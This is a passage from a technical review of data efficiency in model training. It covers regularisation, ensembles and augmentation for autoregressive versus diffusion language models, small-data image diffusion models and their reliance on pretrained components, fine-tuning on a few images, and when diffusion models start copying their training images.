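Nearly half of dropout's lead over diffusion comes from LAMBADA, which tests models on guessing a passage's last word, the same task autoregressive models train on. On the other five benchmarks, dropout leads by about two points, which is still more than diffusion's lead over the standard model. The paper also claims that its diffusion model can outperform Qwen3-0.6B, a model of the same size trained on 36 trillion tokens. The paper's main results don't include Qwen3-0.6B, so this claim deserves little weight.

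The three studies differed in several ways that could account for the conflict.

| Study | Parameters | Unique tokens | Tokens per parameter | Epochs | Best result with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prabhudesai and colleagues | 140 million | 100 million | 0.7 | 50 | No gain |
| Ni and colleagues | 1 billion | 1 billion | 1 | 96 | Gain, but short of diffusion |
| *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* | 0.6 billion | 3 billion | 5 | 120 | Better than diffusion |

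The amount of text per parameter is probably the most important difference. Diffusion models overtake autoregressive ones later when there is more text. With five tokens per parameter, the diffusion model was only 1.25 points ahead of the standard autoregressive model after 120 epochs, so the autoregressive model needed only a small gain from dropout to catch up. The diffusion model's loss was also still falling, so a longer run might have changed the ranking.

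Whether the masking rate is fixed or varies may explain another part of the conflict. Ni and colleagues hid the same share of tokens in every passage, so training at a high masking rate included no clean sentences, even though the tests used them. When the rate varies from passage to passage, some passages are almost intact.

Both groups that tried attention dropout found it of limited use. In the study with 3 billion tokens, a rate of 10% stopped the validation loss from rising but did little for benchmark scores. Dropout worked best in the MLP layers, where Prabhudesai and colleagues didn't try it.

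It remains unclear why dropout at 10% beat diffusion in one study and lost to it in another. The two studies also differed in batch size and training text, and neither group ran the other's settings. In an independent test by Xu and colleagues, stronger regularisation of both models removed most of diffusion's lead, which fits better with the study where dropout won. That test used only 0.4 tokens per parameter, which is some evidence against the idea that text per parameter explains the whole disagreement.

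### Thirty times the usual weight decay

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how good an autoregressive model can get on a fixed amount of text with unlimited compute. They used 200 million tokens of web text. With standard settings and the best number of passes, their best model had a loss of 3.75. More passes raised the loss, and so did increasing the model's size from 600 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

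The remedy was weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step, so that only patterns the data keep reinforcing remain. Each step shrinks a parameter by a fraction equal to the learning rate times a coefficient, usually 0.1. At a learning rate of 0.001, that removes 0.01% of the parameter's value. Kim and colleagues found that their two largest models did best with a coefficient of 3.2, which removes 0.32% at the same learning rate. The smaller models did best with 0.8 at 150 million parameters and 1.6 at 300 million. The smallest model's best value didn't work for the larger ones, so the researchers had to search again at each size.

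With this tuning, larger models were better again. The losses at four sizes fit the curve

L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

where N is the number of parameters in billions. As N grows, the first term shrinks towards zero, so 3.43 is the predicted loss of an infinitely large model. Kim and colleagues call this limit the asymptote and use it to compare methods, since a team with unlimited computation would simply keep enlarging the model.

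They then found that training an ensemble was a better use of the computation than training a larger model. An ensemble is a set of models that are trained separately and make their predictions together. Here, the models started with different parameters and were trained on the text in different orders. The program combines their predictions by averaging their logits, the raw scores behind the probabilities. If one model gives "roof" a probability of 0.9 and "road" 0.1, and another gives each 0.5, the combined prediction is 0.75 for "roof" and 0.25 for "road".

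An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each was enough to beat a loss of 3.43, the predicted limit for a single model of any size. With infinitely many models, the predicted loss was 3.34. This prediction fell to 3.27 when each model trained for twice as many epochs with half the weight decay, settings that make a single model overfit and do worse. Following earlier theoretical work, Kim and colleagues suggest that a single model tends to learn only one of several useful features in the data, and that models trained separately learn different ones. In line with this, training ten models jointly as a single network lowered the loss by only 0.02.

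The predicted loss is 3.17 if both the number of models and their size go to infinity. A model with standard settings would need 5.17 times as much text to reach that loss, or a little over 1 billion tokens. That amount is within the range of the experiments, because the team trained standard models on up to 1.6 billion tokens. But the 3.17 is an extrapolation, made by fitting one curve to the limits of several others. Without extrapolation, the savings are smaller, at 2.09 times for the best single model and 3.75 times for an ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each.

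Even a 3.75-fold saving is larger than the roughly threefold saving Ni and colleagues estimated for diffusion. The two figures can't be ranked, because one comes from validation loss and the other from benchmark scores, but they are of the same order of magnitude.

Running an ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute as running one. To avoid this, Kim and colleagues used distillation, in which a new model (the student) learns from the output of a stronger one (the teacher). They had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models generate text without a prompt, mixed it with the original 200 million tokens, and trained a single 300-million-parameter model on the mixture. The ensemble had a loss of 3.32, the student 3.36, and the best model of that size trained without a teacher 3.57. The student kept 83% of the ensemble's gain. Distillation even worked when the teacher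 was a single model the same size as the student. That student reached a loss of about 3.43, as low as the predicted limit for one infinitely large model, provided that its training data included the real text as well as the generated text.

The gains also showed up on benchmarks, where the best ensemble beat the best standard model by an average of 9% on three tests of science and everyday knowledge. In another experiment, the team trained Meta's Llama 3.2 3B further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text from a collection of 73 billion. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6 on three mathematics benchmarks, against 39.2 for one model trained on the full collection. Kim and colleagues count this as a 17.5-fold data saving. This somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because the model trained on the full collection kept its original settings. With the 4 billion tokens, a smaller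 batch size alone had raised the score from 30.6 to 34.5, though weight decay didn't help.

An open contest, qlabs.sh's *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), has since taken ensembles further. Entrants train on 100 million tokens of web text with no limit on computation, and the lowest validation loss wins. In March 2026, qlabs.sh reported that an ensemble of ten models with 1.8 billion parameters each had matched a standard model trained on 1 billion tokens, which would be a tenfold saving in data. This is the organiser's own figure, and a contest with a fixed validation set can reward methods that happen to suit that set.

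### What this does to the effective-data formula

The models that Kim and colleagues trained with standard settings got worse after too many passes over the data. This contradicts the formula for effective data, which can only predict improvement. Muennighoff and colleagues removed most of the overfitted runs before fitting their formula, so it describes an autoregressive model only until overfitting sets in.

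When that happens depends on the settings. Prabhudesai and colleagues trained all their models with a weight decay of 0.1, so their fitted values of R for both kinds of model come from a setting that Kim and colleagues found far too weak for autoregressive models trained on little text. Stronger weight decay would probably narrow the difference between the two kinds but is unlikely to remove it. Even after tuning, Kim and colleagues' single models did best with only 8 or 16 passes over 200 million tokens. Kim and colleagues got their gains by making the models larger and training more of them, while diffusion models gain from hundreds of passes.

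### Making the exercises more varied

Autoregressive models can also keep improving over more passes through the same data if the training task changes from one pass to the next. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, tested several ways to vary the task without altering the network or how it generates text. They trained a model with 150 million parameters on 75 million tokens of web text, about a fortieth of what the Chinchilla law recommends for that size.

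Some of their models trained on text with words missing or replaced at random, such as "Rain fell spoon the old roof", but still had to predict the original, "Rain fell on the old roof". Others read half of the passages backwards. In fill-in-the-middle, which developers use to train coding models, the model received the beginning and end of a passage and had to write the middle. In offset prediction, a label specified how far ahead to predict, so after "Rain fell" the answer might be "on", "the" or "old".

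| Change to the training | Lowest loss | Epoch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.015 | 16 |
| Hide 15% of tokens | 3.910 | 28 |
| Replace 15% of tokens at random | 3.841 | 28 |
| Read half of the passages backwards | 3.910 | 32 |
| Fill in the middle in half of the passages | 3.947 | 16 |
| Predict 1 to 5 tokens ahead, all equally often | 4.016 | 32 |
| Predict 1 to 5 tokens ahead, usually 1 | 3.870 | 60 |
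| Replace 15%, and predict ahead (usually 1) | 3.995 | 44 |
| Read backwards, and predict ahead (usually 1) | 3.841 | 44 |
| Replace 5%, read backwards, and predict ahead (usually 1) | 3.805 | 68 |

The best combination lowered the loss by 0.21, equivalent to narrowing the next token from about 55 equally likely options to 45.

Predicting ahead made no difference when all five distances were equally common, because only a fifth of the passages then trained the model to predict the next token, which is what it was tested on. In the version that worked, the next token was the target about 64% of the time. Random replacement and predicting ahead each helped alone, but together they gave almost no benefit at a replacement rate of 15%, presumably because the wrong words destroyed the context that the model needed to look further ahead. At 5%, and with backwards reading added, the conflict disappeared.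 Fill-in-the-middle reached a lower minimum loss than the baseline, so Chen and colleagues are a little harsh in calling it a failure. But it started to overfit just as early, and by epoch 40 its loss was higher than the baseline's.

They compared most of these models before the final stage of training, in which the learning rate falls. When they completed that stage for eight of the models, the best combination still had the lowest loss, at 3.792 against 4.000 for the baseline. Its benchmark scores were only slightly higher, averaging 42.9% against 41.0%, and many were close to what guessing would give, so the evidence for an improvement comes mainly from the loss.

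Random replacement beat masking at the same rate, so masking doesn't seem to be a uniquely good kind of noise. Masking also helped here, although Prabhudesai and colleagues had found no benefit in a model of almost the same size. One group masked words by replacing them with a special token, and the other by blocking attention to them.

Chen and colleagues' baseline was poorly protected against overfitting. It used a weight decay of 0.033, although Kim and colleagues had found that 0.8 worked best for a model of the same size trained on 200 million tokens. Better-tuned weight decay might have achieved some of the same improvement on its own. The experiments also didn't include a diffusion model, so they can't show how much of the gap to diffusion the changes would close.

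### Is the saving a property of diffusion?

Ordinary language models can probably match most of that saving. Standard autoregressive training makes it easy for a model to memorise a small dataset, and making memorisation harder lets developers use more computation productively on the same text. Diffusion training has this protection built in because it rarely masks a passage the same way twice. Developers have to add and tune the protection for an autoregressive model, but doing so can recover much of the benefit, perhaps all of it when text isn't extremely scarce.

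Diffusion models may keep some advantage when they have one token per parameter or fewer and enough computation for hundreds of passes. Ni and colleagues' results suggest this, and they tuned masking and dropout over a wide range. A fair test would give both kinds of model the best weight decay, dropout and ensemble size for the same budget. Xu and colleagues came closest to this, but they tested only one small model size. Diffusion models could also use ensembles or distillation, so they may be able to achieve the savings recently found for autoregressive models.

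The two approaches also need similar amounts of computation to train. If each of the five models in Kim and colleagues' largest ensemble trained for 16 epochs, as their tuning rule implies, the ensemble took about 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations. That is nearly the same as Prabhudesai and colleagues' best diffusion model, which had half as much text. Kim and colleagues' 600-million-parameter model with standard settings took only about 3 × 10¹⁸. After training, a distilled autoregressive model takes no more computation to run than any other autoregressive model of its size, while a diffusion model still takes a lot.

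This makes restrictions on the quantity of data less harmful to a developer with a small collection. At 200 million tokens, a larger model with well-tuned weight decay does about as well as a standard one with twice the text, so switching to the larger model could make up for losing half of the collection. Kim and colleagues predict from fitted curves that the savings stay about the same as the amount of text grows, but they tested this only up to 1.6 billion tokens.

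At the scale of commercial models, the method would take a very large amount of computation. The largest model in the experiments with 200 million tokens was 140 times the Chinchilla-optimal size for that much text. At the same ratio, a model for 10 trillion tokens would have about 70 trillion parameters, and training it for eight passes would take more than 3 × 10²⁸ operations. A developer could get part of the saving with a smaller model, but how much is unknown at that scale.

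## How few images does an image diffusion model need?

About a million images are enough to train a text-to-image diffusion model that scores as well on simple prompts as some models trained on a billion or more. A model that generates only dogs needs about 26,000. But the models trained on so few images use captions, encoders or images from other models, which were trained on much larger datasets. At least one of the strongest recent image models was still trained on hundreds of millions of images.

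### From billions of images to one million

The first widely used text-to-image models learned from billions of pictures and captions scraped from the web. *E-MMDiT* (Shen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) puts the training set of Stable Diffusion 1.5, released in 2022, at 2 billion images. *How Far Can We Go With ImageNet for Text-to-Image Generation?* (Degeorge, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gives more than 5 billion, probably because it counts the whole of LAION-5B, the public collection that the training images came from.

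The number of training images soon fell. PixArt-α, from 2023, used 25 million. Shen and colleagues also used 25 million, all public, to train a model with only 304 million parameters in a day and a half on eight AMD chips.

Degeorge and colleagues went much lower. They used only ImageNet, a set of 1.28 million photographs that researchers had sorted into 1,000 classes to test image classifiers. Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *LightGen*, used 2 million images, all of them made by other image generators. (LightGen is a hybrid. It fills in hidden patches of an image, much as a text diffusion model fills in words, and a small diffusion network produces the content of each patch.)

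The usual test is GenEval, a set of 553 short prompts that ask for things like three cups or a red car beside a green bench. A detection program checks whether each generated image has the right objects, colours, counts and positions. A perfect score is 1.

| Model | Training images | Parameters | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2 billion or more | 0.9 billion | 0.43 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | about 1 billion | 2 billion | 0.62 |
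| FLUX-dev | not published | 12 billion | 0.67 |
| PixArt-α | 25 million | 0.6 billion | 0.48 |
| E-MMDiT | 25 million | 0.3 billion | 0.66 |
| MIRO | 18 million | 0.3 billion | 0.75 |
| LightGen | 2 million | 0.7 billion | 0.62 |
| ImageNet only | 1.28 million | 1 billion | 0.67 |

The ImageNet model ties with FLUX-dev, a well-known model from Black Forest Labs with 12 times as many parameters, at 0.67 on GenEval. The comparison may favor the ImageNet model, because Degeorge and colleagues had a language model expand GenEval's short prompts, and it isn't clear whether the other models were tested with expanded prompts too. The expansion raised the score of one of their smaller models by up to 0.09. The two models also reach 0.67 in very different ways.

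| GenEval task | ImageNet only | FLUX-dev | MIRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Two objects | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Counting | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Colours | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Position | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| Right colour on right object | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.58 |

On DPG-Bench, which uses longer prompts, the ImageNet model scores 81.2, behind FLUX-dev at 84.0 but ahead of SDXL, an earlier model trained on billions of images, at 74.7. (The paper's abstract claims a lead of 12 points over SDXL, but its own table gives 6.5.)

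The MIRO column is the best evidence that more images still help. MIRO is a training method from some of the same researchers, and the ImageNet model uses it too. The original MIRO model, trained on 18 million images, scores well above the ImageNet model with less than a third of the parameters. Making the ImageNet model bigger doesn't close the gap. In a test without MIRO, the smallest and largest versions both scored 0.61, and Degeorge and colleagues suspect that the small one had already learned most of what it could from ImageNet about composing a scene.

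Small image collections are also reused many times. Wu and colleagues' first training stage ran for 100,000 steps of 2,048 images each, or about 100 passes through their 2 million images. Degeorge and colleagues cite *Abra*, a 2026 scaling study, which found that when compute is the limit, image models do best with roughly ten times as much data per parameter as language models, but tolerate many passes over the same data. Text diffusion models show a similar pattern.

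### Why captions matter so much

ImageNet has class labels but no captions. A diffusion model trained with captions made from the labels, such as "An image of golden retriever", scored only 0.11 on GenEval. Degeorge and colleagues then had LLaVA, a model that describes pictures, write a long caption for every photograph. The same network scored 0.55 when trained on the same photographs with these longer captions.

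This change has by far the largest effect of any in the paper. The short captions contain only about a thousand distinct concepts and no colours, actions or spatial relations. Their omissions also mislead the network. If many retrievers sit on grass and no caption mentions grass, the network learns that grass is part of what "golden retriever" means. ImageNet also has no class for people, so thousands of photographs contain people that the captions never mention.

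The effect also appears at larger scale. In *Lens*, Chen, Wei, Wan and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) trained three identical small models on the same 130 million images, one with brief captions, one with detailed captions and one with an even mixture. The model given only detailed captions did best on GenEval, even though GenEval's prompts are short.

A detailed caption gives the model more to learn from each image, so counting images alone understates how much information the model received.

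### Cropping and mixing

Even with good captions, two of the ImageNet models began to overfit after about 200,000 training steps. Degeorge and colleagues tried two ways to get more variety out of the same photographs.

The first was cropping. Half the time, the network received only part of a photograph, with the crop's coordinates added to the caption. The rest of the caption stayed the same, so the network had to learn which words applied to the visible part.

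The other was CutMix, which pastes one image onto another from a different class. The pasted image covers between a sixteenth and a half of the composite. LLaVA then captions the composite as a single scene, such as penguins standing near a trumpet player or a hot-air balloon above a palace. Most ImageNet images show one object, so the composites help train the network on images with several.

The table gives the best GenEval scores within 400,000 steps. The first three models work on compressed images. A separate network, called an autoencoder, compresses the 196,608 colour values of a small photograph into 4,096 numbers, which the diffusion model learns to generate. JiT-I, which adapts Li and He's design, works directly on pixels.

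| Model | Captions only | With crops | With CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiT-I | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| TextRIN-I | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| SiT-I | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| JiT-I | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

CutMix helped all three compressed models, though the gain was large only for SiT-I. Cropping helped SiT-I but slightly hurt the other two, so the paper's claim that both methods improve compressed models is too broad. Both methods made the pixel model worse. Degeorge and colleagues think the autoencoder smooths over the unnatural edges in the composite images, while a pixel model is trained on them at full sharpness. The pixel model also hadn't overfitted without these methods, so it had less to gain from them.

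### Using flawed images at the right noise level

A network trained on composites might learn to draw the seams. Degeorge and colleagues mostly avoided this by using composites only when the training noise was heavy enough to hide the seams.

The same reasoning applies to almost any flaw in an image. Training mixes a picture x with noise ε as z = t·x + (1 − t)·ε. Suppose a flaw, such as a seam or a compression artefact, changes some pixel values by 0.1. At t = 0.9 the flaw contributes 0.09 to the mixture, about as much as the noise, whose typical size is 0.1, so the network can detect the flaw and will learn to reproduce it. At t = 0.2 the flaw contributes 0.02 against noise of 0.8 and practically disappears. The overall layout survives that much noise, and the network can learn it from a flawed picture as well as from a good one.

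So the recipe has three steps:

1. Draw a noise level.
2. If the noise is below a threshold, use an ordinary photograph.
3. If it is above the threshold, use a composite with probability p and an ordinary photograph otherwise.

Using composites for heavily noised examples worked best at a probability of 0.25. When every heavily noised example was a composite, the GenEval score fell below that of a model trained with no composites at all. Allowing composites at lower noise levels also worsened FID. Some seams still appear in the output, and prompts that combine unrelated things sometimes produce two pictures stuck together.

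Daras and colleagues have developed this idea furthest, in a series of papers on training with damaged images. The original *Ambient Diffusion* (2023) used photographs with most of their pixels missing. A network trained to restore only the surviving pixels could copy them from its input. The researchers therefore removed more pixels, whose values they knew, and scored the network on those as well. Since the input doesn't show which gaps will be scored, the network has to fill them all plausibly. *How Much is a Noisy Image Worth?* (2024) found that training on noisy images alone did not match training on clean ones, but that a mostly noisy dataset with about a tenth of its images clean came close.

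*Ambient Diffusion Omni* (2025) is closest to the recipe above. For each poor image, it finds the noise level at which a classifier can no longer tell the image from a good one, and trains on the image only above that level. It also uses pictures of the wrong subject at low noise levels, where the network needs only fine local texture. For example, cat fur can help train a model of dogs.

For a developer with few good images, this widens the supply, since blurred, compressed or off-topic pictures become usable for part of the training.

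### Choosing which images to keep

Discarding the least useful images also reduces the number a model needs. In *Alchemist*, Ding, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a small network, the rater, to do this for 30 million web images from LAION.

The rater gives every image a weight, and two copies of a small image generator train on the weighted images. One copy learns only from these images, while the other also learns from a separate validation set that represents what the developer wants. If an image has a lower loss in the copy that also trained on the validation set, such as 0.40 compared with 0.50 in the other, learning the image is consistent with what the developer wants, and the rater raises its weight. If the loss is higher in that copy, such as 0.55 compared with 0.50, the rater lowers the weight.

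Ding and colleagues then simplify the calculation by assuming that the second loss is close to zero. This leaves only the image's own loss, so the rater favours images that are easy to learn. That would explain why the top-rated images were mostly plain objects on white backgrounds, and why a model trained on the top 20% had a worse FID (48.2) than one trained on a random 20% (about 20.7). The team therefore discards the very top of the ranking and samples mainly from the middle and lower-middle, where the images are detailed but still learnable.

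All of the models in the table have 300 million parameters and made three passes through their images.

| Training images | FID (lower is better) | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 million | 17.48 | 0.2752 |
| Random half | 19.70 | 0.2632 |
| Half with the best aesthetic scores | 17.36 | 0.2604 |
| Half chosen by Alchemist | 16.20 | 0.2645 |
| 20% chosen by Alchemist | 18.22 | 0.2367 |

The half of the images selected by Alchemist gives a better FID than the full set, and its selected 20% gives a better FID than a random half. But the model trained on the full set follows prompts best, as measured by GenEval, and the selected 20% scores clearly worse than a random half on that benchmark. Images chosen by an off-the-shelf aesthetic filter also match the full set on FID, so much of the benefit is available without Alchemist.

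These models are autoregressive, so the result may not carry over to diffusion. In the one test on a FLUX-family model, fine-tuning on 6 million selected images improved FID by only 0.43 over random selection.

Selection reduces the number of images in the final training run, but somebody still has to hold all 30 million to choose among them. This means a developer without access to the full pool can't select the best half.

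### Borrowing another network's eyes

An image generator has to learn what objects look like before it can draw them well. Developers can transfer some of this knowledge from other networks that have already learned it. For example, in *MiniDog*, Esmailizadeh, Leng and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model with 22 million parameters on 26,000 ImageNet photographs of 20 dog breeds. Training took 55 minutes on four consumer graphics cards.

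The borrowing works through an extra term in the loss, a technique called representation alignment or REPA:

1. Pass the clean photograph through a pretrained image encoder whose parameters stay fixed. For each small patch, the encoder outputs a list of numbers that describes what is there.
2. Pass the noisy version through the diffusion model, and read out its internal values for the same patches a third of the way through the network.
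3. Use a small extra layer to convert those values into the encoder's format, and measure how far they are from the encoder's description.
4. Add half of this distance to the ordinary diffusion loss.

To reduce the distance, the diffusion model has to recognise what each patch shows despite the noise. The encoder is needed only during training, so inspecting the finished model would not reveal that one was used.

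With this term, MiniDog reached a lower FID than without it at the same number of training steps. FID also varied with the choice of encoder, from 8.32 to 9.65 across the four encoders with the same version of the method. These scores compare MiniDog's output with its own training photographs, so they are weak evidence of how well it generalises. Shen and colleagues use the same technique in their 25-million-image model.

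### What the count leaves out

Degeorge and colleagues trained their diffusion network on only 1.28 million images, but the full system also includes pretrained parts that learned from other data. Their paper names most of these parts but doesn't describe the data used to train them, which the parts' developers have documented to varying degrees.

| Pretrained part | What it does | What it learned from |
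|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's autoencoder | Compresses each image and restores it at the end | Photographs from Open Images, then pictures from LAION |
| Flan-T5-XL | Converts captions into numbers for the generator | Web text from C4, then about 1,800 language tasks |
| LLaVA-NeXT, image half (OpenAI's CLIP) | Looks at the picture to be captioned | 400 million captioned images from the web |
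| LLaVA-NeXT, language half (Llama 3 8B) | Writes the caption | 15 trillion tokens of text |
| Reward models, for MIRO | Score each training image for appeal and fit to its caption | Usually people's choices between generated images, added to an encoder trained on web images |
| Prompt extender | Lengthens prompts at test time | Not stated |

Through CLIP alone, the system depends on over 300 times as many images as the paper's title suggests. But its parts aren't equally important. The pixel model has no autoencoder and still scores 0.54. MIRO added 0.05 to the score in the team's test. The captioner is essential, since the score was 0.11 before LLaVA's captions.

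People could have written the captions instead. If each took two minutes, 1.28 million captions would take about 43,000 hours, or a year's work for about 20 people. That would be expensive for a university group but a trivial expense for a large company. The dependence on web-trained models is therefore partly for convenience, though the text encoder would still need a lot of text.

LightGen depends even more heavily on other models. FLUX and DALL-E 3 made its training images from captions that other large models had written. Its later stage, which trains the model to prefer better pictures, used real images from LAION that aren't included in the count of 2 million. Wu and colleagues found that performance levelled off at around 1 million images and concluded that diversity matters more than volume. This conclusion is weakly supported, because their reported experiments vary the number of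 images but not their diversity. The plateau may just be the point at which a 0.7-billion-parameter model has learned what it can from the models that generated its data.

MiniDog also relies on existing models at every stage. Its autoencoder, text encoder and image encoder were all pretrained, and the image encoder had itself been trained using three other encoders. If a developer had to account for the origin of everything in such a chain, it would be hard.

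All of these systems depend on models that someone else had already trained on a large collection of images. If those models stay available, a new restriction on collecting images does little to stop a developer from building on them. If a rule also covered models trained on closed images, most of the small-data results above would no longer be evidence that developers can manage without large collections.

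### What strong models do instead

Microsoft's Lens, a 3.8-billion-parameter model released in May 2026, uses other companies' models as freely as the small models do, but it still trained on 800 million images. GPT-4.1 captioned every image, averaging about 109 words per caption. The text encoder comes from OpenAI and the autoencoder from Black Forest Labs. The Lens team chose both because they made training faster.

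Lens's savings are in computation. Training it took 192,000 hours on A100 chips, against 314,000 hours on much faster H800 chips for Z-Image, a rival with 6 billion parameters. Adjusted for the chips' peak speeds, that is 19.3% of Z-Image's computation. The figure excludes captioning 800 million images with GPT-4.1, which the team treats as a one-time expense because future models can reuse the captions.

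Lens scores 0.93 on GenEval, far above any model in the small-data group, although part of that score comes from reinforcement learning after the main training and from a language model that rewrites the prompts. The first stage of training processed about 1.2 billion images, or one and a half passes through the collection, and a developer with a collection that large has little reason to repeat it a hundred times.

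Lens was trained on 800 million images, which suggests that its well-funded team, though looking for efficiency, thought it better to cut something other than data. This doesn't prove that the model needed that many images, because the team doesn't report how the same model would do with 80 million or 8 million.

### What a million images can't teach

GenEval asks for everyday objects, and a model can do well on it while lacking much of what people use image generators for.

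Rendering text is the clearest case. Janus-Pro, an open model with 7 billion parameters, scores 0.80 on GenEval but 0.019 on LongText, a test of rendering sentences inside pictures. Lens scores 0.937 on LongText, and its training set includes private collections of posters and slides, along with artificial images of text on random backgrounds in many fonts and colours. Degeorge and colleagues report no test of text rendering, and ImageNet photographs contain little text. This gap may be easy to fill, because a program can generate training images of text without anyone's permission.

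Named people and rare objects are harder. A captioning model will usually describe a politician in the background of a photograph as "a man in a suit", so the generator isn't trained on the name. If ImageNet has no picture of a particular face, building or instrument, cropping and captioning can't add one. Degeorge and colleagues show that their model can approximate an unfamiliar thing by combining familiar ones, such as a tortoise with a giraffe's neck. That works for an imaginary animal, but not for a portrait, which has to look like a specific person.

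The range of scenes and styles also suffers. An early version of the ImageNet model had an FID of 6.3 against ImageNet photographs it hadn't trained on, but 45.7 against COCO, a collection of more cluttered everyday scenes. Automatic judges of visual appeal also prefer other models' pictures. On PickScore, which predicts which image people would choose, the final ImageNet model gets 20.8, below even Stable Diffusion 1.5 at 21.3, while FLUX-dev gets 22.9. (Another such judge, ImageReward, does put it above Stable Diffusion 1.5.)

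### Adapting a finished model

Claims that a diffusion model can learn from five photographs refer to teaching one new thing to an already trained model, not to training a model from scratch.

Ruiz and colleagues made this popular with *DreamBooth* (2022). They take three to five photographs of a particular dog and caption them with a rarely used word, as in "a [rare word] dog". They then briefly train the whole model further on these photographs so that it links the word to that dog. To keep the model able to draw other dogs, they mix in pictures of ordinary dogs that it generated before this training. The model can then draw the particular dog on a beach or in a spacesuit. *An Image is Worth One Word* (Gal and colleagues, 2022) leaves the network unchanged and searches for a new word, in the form of a list of numbers, that makes the existing model produce the subject.

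A common compromise is LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small correction. For a 1,024 by 1,024 table of parameters, the correction might be the product of a 1,024 by 8 table and an 8 by 1,024 table. The correction then has about 16,000 adjustable numbers instead of a million, so it takes less compute to train and has less capacity to memorise.

Few images are enough because the model has already learned how dogs move, how light falls on fur and what a beach looks like. The five photographs only have to show how this dog differs from others. The total data requirement is therefore the five photographs plus all the images used to train the original model.

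Adaptation can also change a model's general style. Esmailizadeh and colleagues trained MiniDog further on 2,000 images generated by FLUX, which took 15 minutes and raised its PickScore from 18.4 to 19.6. Its FID against the original photographs got worse, because its dogs now looked like those FLUX generates.

This makes it hard to keep a particular subject out of image models by restricting data. Removing an artist or celebrity from a training set of a billion images has little lasting effect if any user can add them back with five pictures. Adaptation is much less useful for replacing a large, varied body of restricted images, because each new subject needs its own examples and someone has to know in advance what is missing.

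## When does a diffusion model trained on little data start copying it?

Small diffusion models trained on a hundred photographs mostly reproduce those photographs. With about a thousand simple images, they can generate new ones if training stops before they start copying. With 100,000, the choice of training images hardly affects what they generate. A larger model can need more images to avoid copying, and the experiments so far are too small to show how many a commercial model needs. Each pass through the data also makes copying more likely, so most of the data savings described so far, which depend on repetition, increase that risk.

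### The perfect denoiser only copies

For a noisy mixture z = t·x + (1 − t)·ε and a finite set of training images x₁ to xₙ, the prediction with the lowest average squared error has an exact formula:

best prediction = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, with wᵢ proportional to exp(−‖z − t·xᵢ‖² / (2(1 − t)²))

Each weight is the probability that z came from the corresponding training image. The weights add up to 1, so the prediction is a weighted average of the training set. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) explains why a sampler that follows this formula can only produce copies.

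If the training set is two images of 3 by 3 pixels, one all black (every pixel −1) and one all white (every pixel 1), the best prediction for every pixel is tanh(t·S/(1 − t)²). Here S is the sum of the nine noisy pixels, and tanh is a function that rises smoothly from −1 to 1.

Suppose S is 1.7 at t = 0.1. The white image gets a weight of 60% and the black one 40%, so the prediction is a slightly light grey. The sampler moves a little towards it, which raises the weight of the white image and makes the next prediction lighter. By t = 0.5, S has passed 4 and the weight of the black image is below one in a million. The result is the white training image, whereas it would have been the black one if S had been negative.

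The same feedback operates with a million training images, so a model that generates anything new has not found the best solution to its training problem. In *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, Marion and Wu (2026) sort the proposed explanations for this into three groups: the network is too small to memorise the data, its design steers it towards other solutions, or training stops too early.

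### Patches from different pictures

Kamb and Ganguli's explanation concerns the network's design. They studied convolutional networks, which predict each pixel from a window of nearby pixels and apply the same rule everywhere. The best prediction under these limits is still a weighted average, but of small patches instead of whole images, with separate weights for each pixel. Distant parts of a sample can therefore match different training images.

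With the black and white pair, larger images and a 3-by-3 window, the sampler can produce any black-and-white pattern in which each pixel matches the majority colour in its window. For example, it can produce an image that is black on the left half and white on the right, but not a lone black pixel on white. The number of possible patterns grows exponentially with image size.

The theory predicts individual outputs well. After fitting the formula's window sizes to trained convolutional networks, Kamb and Ganguli gave both the same starting noise. On four sets of small images, the median r² (the share of variation explained) was roughly 0.9 to 0.96. The formula also reproduced the networks' errors, such as trousers with three legs. These occur because the windows are less than about five pixels wide late in generation, so nothing coordinates the number of legs. For a network with attention,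 which connects distant parts of the image, the median fell to 0.77, still above the copying formula's 0.48.

Patchworks like these are new but not necessarily good. Marion and Wu distinguish novelty, meaning that samples aren't copies, from fidelity, meaning that they look like the real data. A useful model needs both, and fidelity requires far more than two training images.

### Two networks with no image in common

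Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues tested how much a diffusion model's output depends on its particular training images (*Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, 2023). They drew two non-overlapping sets of celebrity faces, trained a network with 7.6 million parameters on each, and generated images from both networks starting from the same noise. The sets ranged in size from one to 100,000 images, each 80 by 80 pixels.

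With up to 100 faces, each network reproduced its own training pictures. With 1,000, the samples resembled a training face but had distorted regions. With 100,000, the two networks usually generated nearly the same new face from the same starting noise, although they had no training pictures in common. Some starting noise still led to two different people, but the networks probably couldn't have agreed so often without learning what faces are like in general. At 100,000 images, they also showed no overfitting after 1,000 passes through the data.

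Kadkhodaie and colleagues trace this to the network's preference for smooth, wave-like patterns that follow the outlines in a picture. To test this, they scrambled the pixels of all 100,000 faces in the same way. A perfect denoiser would do just as well on the scrambled faces, because it could unscramble them first, but the trained network did much worse. Photographs suit these networks, so other kinds of data may need larger training sets than those measured here.

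### Stopping before the copying starts

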